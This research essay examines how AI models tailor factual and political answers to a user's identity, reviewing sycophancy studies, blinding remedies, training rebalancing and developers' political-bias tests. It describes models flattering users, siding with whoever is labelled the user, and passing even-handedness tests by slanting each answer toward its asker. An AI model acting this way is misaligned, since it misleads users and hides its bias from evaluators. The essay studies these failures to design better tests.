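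That caution could work in the opposite direction for beliefs that mark membership in a group. The gun owner risks nothing at the club by posting that permitless carry lowers crime, but a good deal by denying it. He might privately accept a correction and keep repeating the club's position. Researchers who asked only about his beliefs would then overestimate how much the assistant had changed what he tells his friends.

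### Getting people to weigh evidence for themselves

An assistant could persuade a gun owner of the right answer about carry laws but still leave him just as likely to dismiss the next study he dislikes. To find out whether it had improved how he weighs evidence, researchers would have to look at which evidence he chooses to read afterwards, how carefully he reads it, or whether he can tell a good study from a bad one.

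*Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks* tested a chatbot that only asks questions, without supplying facts. Street epistemology means asking people how they came to a belief and how reliable their reasons are. The participants believed a conspiracy theory but weren't completely sure of it. Talking to the chatbot weakened their belief, and so did writing down their reasons or doubts without it.

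This seems to contradict *Just the facts*, where an AI without counterevidence had no effect. Some of the change may have been a statistical artefact. The researchers selected people who had rated their belief between 6 and 9 out of 10 and compared each person's ratings before and after. Such ratings tend to drift towards the middle when people answer again, even without an intervention. People may also argue back when an AI tries to persuade them, but think of their own doubts when it only asks questions.

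People can doubt a belief without weighing the evidence for it. Reflection weakened ordinary beliefs, such as that spicy food is good for the metabolism, about as much as it weakened conspiracy theories. A method that improved people's judgement should have weakened only the beliefs that lack good evidence. The people most inclined to see conspiracies everywhere didn't change on average, and neither did those who said it was extremely important to them that their belief was accurate. The researchers suspect that this second group was confident of being right.

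A study of a news chatbot came closer to measuring how people seek evidence. In *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust of conspiracy believers*, Dolan (2026) describes Infobot, which Shreya Dubey and colleagues built to offer eight headlines about climate change. Four reflected mainstream science, and four argued against climate action or called climate change a hoax. Participants chose at least four summaries to read, and the software recorded their choices and reading times.

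In the first experiment, with 177 Americans, people with strong conspiracy beliefs trusted Infobot more than other participants did and were keener to use something like it again. The same pattern appeared in a second experiment comparing 23 people who believed in climate conspiracies with 35 who did not. In the first experiment, both groups opened similar numbers of mainstream and alternative articles, but the conspiracy believers spent significantly less time on the mainstream summaries than on the alternative ones.

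Counting clicks alone would therefore have made the conspiracy believers look more open-minded than they were. The design also encouraged balanced clicking, because a headline disappeared once someone had read its summary, leaving fewer of the kind they preferred. There was no version of Infobot with only mainstream articles, so the study can't show that balance earned the believers' trust. They may only have liked seeing their own side represented. Dubey accepts that giving a hoax theory the same space as established science could make it seem respectable. That danger is smaller for permitless carry, where the direct studies are mixed.

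In *Listen for a change*, good listening made people think more about what they heard but didn't change their final views. That is a failure by the usual measure of persuasion, but it may be a modest success if the aim is for people to weigh evidence. That depends on whether they thought about the message fairly or just looked harder for objections.

People's willingness to hear the other side again can also change after a single conversation. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, people discussed a political misconception with an AI, and some were given a message portraying it as politically biased. Those given the stronger version of the message found the AI less persuasive, by 0.31 standard deviations. They were also less willing to use AI to challenge their opinions in future, by 0.20 standard deviations. This second effect is small and based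 on stated intentions, not behavior. But if the gun owner's friends convince him that his assistant is against people like him, he may stop asking it for the other side's evidence, so wording its answers carefully would not help.

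## Designing and testing assistants that support evidence-seeking

Developers can change what an assistant knows about its user when it answers, how it picks evidence, and what its training rewards. The evidence for most of these changes is indirect, and each could make the assistant worse for users who are right. The political-bias tests that developers publish wouldn't reliably show whether the changes worked, because an assistant can do well on some of them by flattering both sides equally.

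### Keeping the profile out of the facts

An assistant could write its answer in two passes. It would first answer the factual question without seeing the user profile. In the second pass, it would see the profile and adjust the tone, reading level and examples without changing the claims. The gun owner and the gun-control volunteer would then see the same studies of permitless carry in the same order, though the gun owner's version might explain a sampling problem with an example from the shooting range.

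Withholding the profile should undo the rise in inappropriate agreement that Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured, though it would make little difference for a model like Claude 4.6 Opus, which the profile barely affected. The second pass could also bring the slant back, for example by moving the unwelcome studies to a clause at the end, so a developer would have to compare the two versions.

A bigger difficulty is that some details in a profile affect which answer is correct. The gun owner's home state determines which carry law applies to him, and a pregnant woman asking about a drug needs an answer that accounts for her pregnancy. Withholding only group memberships and past opinions therefore makes more sense than withholding the whole profile. Even then, the user's wording may reveal his politics, and a model with no information about him may still tailor its answer to an assumed user,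 as Törnberg and Schimmel's results suggest.

### Consulting a copy that doesn't know the user

Christian and Mazor (2026) found in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* that telling the model to ignore who is asking, though simpler, works badly. They wrote 60 disputes between two people, over things like an overhanging tree or an inheritance, and asked two models which person they would side with. Every prompt contained both people's accounts in full. Only the order and the labels changed, so "my side" in one prompt was "their side" in another.

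Labelling an account "my side" rather than giving it the other label raised the log odds that GPT-4.1 would favour it by 9.3 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 11,000. For Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the log odds rose by 16.1. Telling GPT-4.1 to ignore which person was the user, or to estimate what it would have said without knowing, reduced the bias but didn't remove it. Telling it not to be sycophantic made it side against the user, by 5.9 log odds. Qwen2.5-7B's bias towards the user stayed above 11 log odds under every instruction.

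People also find it hard to disregard something they know when making a judgement, but a model can consult a copy of itself that hasn't been given the information. It sends a fresh copy the same question with the user's identity removed, reads the copy's answer and then replies. Here the copy's prompt labelled the two sides only as "Person D's side" and "Person Q's side". GPT-4.1 followed the copy's verdict in 79% of cases, and its bias towards the user became much smaller. It still followed the copy more often when the verdict favoured the user (83%) than when it didn't (76%), and Christian and Mazor interpret this gap as knowing sycophancy. But the method leaves a record of both verdicts, so a developer can see when the model overruled its copy.

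The researchers had to supply the copy's answers because the models rarely chose to consult a copy about a dispute, and when they did, they often left out information it needed. A factual question should be easier to separate from personal details, because "Does permitless carry raise violent crime?" makes sense even if the model doesn't know who asked it or why. But the disputes had no correct answers, so the experiment shows only that a model's verdict can become less dependent on the user, not that it becomes more accurate. Consulting the copy also costs money and makes the user wait.

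GPT-4.1's swing against users shows how a remedy can overshoot. In an invented example, users make 100 claims, of which 70 are true and 30 false:

| | Before the remedy | After the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Share of false claims the assistant challenges | 60% | 90% |
| Share of true claims it challenges | 5% | 20% |
| False claims it leaves standing | 12 | 3 |
| True claims it wrongly challenges | 3.5 | 14 |
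| Total mistakes | 15.5 | 17 |

A developer has to track how often an assistant strongly challenges valid claims, as well as how often it fails to challenge false ones. The remedy would look like a great success to a developer who counted only the second, even if the assistant also disputed the gun owner's correct claim that the direct studies of permitless carry are mixed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grader counts a strong challenge to a valid claim as a mistake, but their rate of inappropriate agreement doesn't include it.

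### Choosing evidence before looking at the user's view

An assistant could imitate the random list that worked best in the number game. It would search with a neutral version of the question, group articles that report the same study, and choose what to show by quality and relevance. It would look at the user's opinion only afterwards, to see what needed explaining. The search matters because current assistants often look things up. In an April 2026 update on election safeguards, Anthropic reported that two Claude models searched the web for 92% and 95% of test questions about the US midterms.

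An assistant can present evidence impartially without splitting it evenly between sides. If fifteen independent studies each double the odds that a claim is true and five each halve them, together they should multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. An assistant that showed five from each side would leave the odds unchanged, so it would misinform whichever side was wrong even though it treated both alike.

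This method also suits some requests poorly. If the gun owner is preparing for a debate, he might ask for the best case for permitless carry rather than a representative sample. The assistant can make that case and add a sentence on what it left out.

### Changing what training rewards

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest collecting preference data from more representative raters and then rebalancing the data before training. Developers would sort the comparisons by whether the user's claim was valid, what it was about and how open the user seemed to disagreement. They would then give less weight to comparisons in which the preferred response agreed with a user who needed correcting.

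Suppose that on false claims the more agreeable answer wins 58 of 100 comparisons. Giving each of those wins a weight of 42/58, or about 0.72, removes the advantage. Doing the same for true claims would be a mistake, because it would teach the model that it makes no difference whether the user is right. So someone has to label the claims as true or false first, and any labeling errors would affect the training.

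The same correction wouldn't suit every dataset. As the stakes of a claim rose from low to high, the lean towards agreeable answers rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 points in HH-RLHF. Rebalancing ratings also doesn't change the example answers used in supervised fine-tuning.

Delayed ratings are meant to stop training from rewarding answers that please people only at first. The assistant might ask two weeks later whether an answer had held up. The ratings from Claude users suggest that this would work better for regretted actions than for false beliefs, since after two weeks the gun owner will know whether a recipe worked but won't know any more about carry laws.

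For contested facts, a delayed rating helps only if the user learns something relevant in the meantime. The developer could show the user the studies that the answer left out, then ask for a new rating. Fewer people would respond than now click a thumbs-up, and the respondents might not be typical. They might also rate the assistant lower for showing them unwelcome studies.

### The tests developers use now

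OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to neutral to emotionally charged conservative. A second model, GPT-5 thinking, scores each answer from 0 to 1, with lower scores for less bias, based on five faults: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying the user's slant, presenting political opinions as the assistant's own, covering one side selectively, and refusing to engage for no good reason.

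The older models' worst scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and OpenAI says the GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30%. Charged questions produced the most bias, and liberal ones produced more than conservative ones. The test does not cover web search.

OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real responses showed signs of political bias. That figure covers all responses, most of which have nothing to do with politics. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) found that about 5.75% of US conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics, public policy or social issues. If ChatGPT's share were similar, 0.01% of all responses would be about 0.17% of the political ones, or one in 575. That is still low, though the grader could easily miss an omission.

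Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test using 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, with each pair approaching a topic from opposing political perspectives. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two answers were similarly deep, engaged and well supported. On this measure of even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Small differences between companies mean little, because the Claude models ran with a standing instruction to be even-handed, whereas GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one.

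The grading is consistent but not always right. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of even-handedness judgements, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. However, Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers when one sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked.

Scores have since risen close to the maximum. *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), on the machine-run news site The Stochastic Parrot, reports that Anthropic gave three Claude 5.5 models 99% for even-handedness in October 2026. The site tested two of them on its own 36 prompt pairs, and its two automated judges passed 34 to 36 pairs for each model. A test this small can't confirm a figure like 99%, since even a perfect score is compatible with a true rate of about 90%. OpenAI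 published no new scores when it updated *Election information and safeguards in 2026* that October.

Outside researchers have also tested whether assistants favour particular parties. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a study of about 148,000 texts that six models wrote on 107 Swedish political issues. The models favoured no single party and usually took positions near the middle, though Grok deviated on migration, crime and gender.

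### How an assistant can flatter both sides and pass

Suppose the gun owner asks what research supports the claim that permitless carry lowers crime, and the volunteer asks the same about the claim that it raises crime. The assistant gives each three detailed paragraphs, five real studies and a confident conclusion. The answers match in depth, engagement and strength of evidence, so the pair counts as even-handed, even though both users come away surer of what they already thought.

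Suppose the assistant slants its answers to two users on opposite sides by *s* towards each user's side. A test of equal treatment compares the sizes of the two slants, and their difference is *s* − *s* = 0 for any value of *s*. A test for an overall political lean averages the slants with their signs, which also gives (*s* − *s*)/2 = 0. Neither test measures the distance between the two answers, which is 2*s*.

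An assistant can score high for even-handedness on paired requests and still tailor its answers a lot to the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%, but it was also one of the six models whose answers moved from the Democratic to the Republican side when the user in Törnberg and Schimmel's study claimed to be a conservative Republican. Those were questions of opinion, so the shift doesn't show that the model would change its factual claims.

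Both companies have measures that could catch some of this. Anthropic separately counts how often answers acknowledge opposing views, and its models did so in 46% and 35% of cases. Many of the prompts asked for a one-sided essay or story, though, and leaving out the other side isn't a fault in those answers. OpenAI's test is better suited to the problem because it penalises amplifying the user's slant and covering one side selectively. But its grader has to detect what an answer left out, and the published test doesn't give the model being tested a profile of the user.

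### One question, nine conditions

A better test would keep the question the same and change only what the assistant knows about the user. If the question is whether permitless carry affects violent crime, the assistant could have no profile of the user, a profile of a shooting-club member, or a profile of a gun-control volunteer. Each of these could be paired with a user who states no opinion, says the law lowers violent crime, or says it raises it, for nine conditions in total.

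Fu and colleagues show one way to keep identity and opinion apart. Their 900 stand-alone arguments expressed opinions but avoided references to religion, occupation, age group or place, and the researchers scanned all of them for such clues. The profiles would need to convey identity without opinion, so they could mention the club and its competitions but not what the user thinks about carry laws.

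The table gives invented results for the assistant's stated confidence that permitless carry raises violent crime:

| Profile | No opinion stated | Says it lowers crime | Says it raises crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 52% | 68% |
| Shooting-club member | 50% | 45% | 58% |
| Gun-control volunteer | 70% | 62% | 75% |

When users state no opinion, the club member gets an answer of 50% and the volunteer gets 70%, so identity changes the answer by 20 points. Opinion changes it by 16 points when the assistant has no profile. The club member's and volunteer's answers average 60%, the same as with no profile, so a test for overall lean would not detect this difference. A club member who says that the law raises crime gets 58%, ten points lower than a stranger who says the same thing, because the assistant moves its answer toward his club's view and away from his own.

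Measuring stated confidence isn't enough, because the assistant could keep that number fixed while slanting the rest of the answer. Before the test, specialists would list what a good answer should include. For permitless carry, the list would cover both the older studies and the direct ones, along with the weaknesses of each. Graders who couldn't see the profile would record which points appeared, how prominently, and whether anything was false. They would ignore differences in tone and examples. They would score prominence separately, because an answer that mentions the older studies only in its last clause would still count as including them.

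Answers to the same prompt also vary from one run to the next. If the stated confidence had a standard deviation of 15 points, a developer would need about 140 answers per condition to reliably detect a 5-point difference between two conditions. That makes fewer than 1,300 answers across all conditions, which a developer could easily generate.

An assistant could still pass by giving everyone the same wrong answer, or by contradicting everyone. The test should therefore include some questions where the evidence favours the gun owner's side, some where it favours the volunteer's, and some, like the skin cream question, where no group has a position. Testers should also repeat the questions after weeks of ordinary conversation, since a pasted profile may affect a model differently from its own memory.

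### A trial on people

Even a clear shift in the assistant's answers wouldn't show that users' beliefs change. A trial could recruit equal numbers of people who lean towards gun rights and gun control, record their beliefs, and randomly assign them to four groups. One group would get no assistance, another would search the web, a third would use an assistant with its normal user profile, and the fourth would use the same assistant with the profile withheld from its factual answers. Comparing the two assistant groups would show the effect of withholding the profile. Comparing each with the unassisted group would show whether either version amplifies beliefs.

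Participants would give a probability for each of several factual statements. A standard score is the squared difference between that probability and the truth, counted as 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one, so lower scores are better. Suppose a statement is true and the gun owner starts at 20% and the volunteer at 80%. Their scores are 0.64 and 0.04, an average of 0.34. If an assistant moves them to 40% and 90%, the average falls to about 0.19 and the gap between them shrinks from 60 points to 50. If it moves both to 50%, the gap disappears, but the average is 0.25. The trial has to measure both accuracy and agreement, because here the participants are less accurate on average when they agree completely than when they still differ by 50 points.

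Researchers can't score people's beliefs about the effect of permitless carry for accuracy, because there is no agreed answer. They could instead ask people to judge statements about what the studies found, or to predict results due for publication before the follow-up.

About six weeks later, everyone would answer the questions again and read a new study that favoured one side. The change in each person's belief would show how far they had discounted the study. Comparing the groups would show whether using an assistant for weeks had made people more or less willing to learn from the other side. The researchers could also record which further articles people chose to open.

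To test the role of identity, half of each group could first read about real people on their own side who reject its usual position. If loyalty drives the effect of an agreeable assistant, that effect should weaken for these participants. It should change less if people are only relying on their prior beliefs.

Such a trial would need roughly 1,600 people per group to detect a change of 0.2 standard deviations in the gap, about what Conlon and Schwardmann found, if each person answered one question. Using more questions and adjusting for people's starting beliefs would reduce that number, but testing whether identity alters the effect would increase it. The researchers should also follow up with people who stop using their assistant, because those who found it annoying may be the ones it was challenging.

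### Who decides, and on whose behalf

Scoring accuracy requires someone to decide what is accurate, and partisans won't all trust the same people. Much of the proposed test avoids this problem, because checking whether the answer changes with the user's club requires no view on the effects of permitless carry. For the rest, specialists with different political views could agree on the list of points in advance and mark a question as contested where they couldn't agree. They may still be wrong, and an assistant that gives everyone the same answer would then spread their error to all its users.

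*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes asking the public whether an assistant's answers on controversial topics are neutral. As many people as possible on each side should say that an answer fairly includes their perspective, and the percentage who say so should be the same on both sides. Both sides would have to judge the same answer, since an assistant could otherwise win approval by giving each side a different, flattering one. Approval also works better as a test for values than for facts, because a side that believes something false may never approve of a plain correction as much as the other side does.

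Measures of perceived bias have the same weakness, because people tend to see an agreeable chatbot as unbiased. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes useful research by Andrew Hall and two coauthors in which users overwhelmingly perceived some popular models as left-leaning, and a small change to the prompt produced answers that more users trusted.

A different objection is that the gun owner asked a question, not for help with his thinking. Anthropic has trained Claude on the statement that it isn't its place "to push humans to challenge their perspectives". The objection is reasonable against an assistant that adds an unrequested rebuttal to every answer. It is weaker against one that doesn't choose facts according to his club, because choosing facts to suit him also steers him, and he can't see it happening. An assistant can't avoid the problem by trying to leave beliefs unchanged,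 either. As Stray points out, a machine with that goal would lie to keep people from changing their minds.

The best compromise is probably to give everyone the same evidence by default and let users decide whether to tailor it. The gun owner could ask for the strongest case for his side, or tell the assistant to use his profile, as long as it told him what that changed. People seem to want this kind of help more than verdicts. Anthropic found that users asked whom or what to vote for in only about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude, and more often asked for information that could help them decide for themselves, such as where candidates stood.

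A US executive order from July 2025 addresses a related problem: it tries to keep "woke" AI out of government use. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) noted that October that it was unclear how companies could comply. The order covers what federal agencies buy, so it doesn't directly govern the assistant on the gun owner's phone, but it may still influence what companies measure. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic publicised its work on even-handedness as the Trump administration stepped up its campaign against "woke AI".

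The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban might cover a chatbot that talked someone into a ruinous investment, but it probably wouldn't cover a slanted summary of research on carry laws, because it would be hard to show that the summary had significantly harmed its reader.
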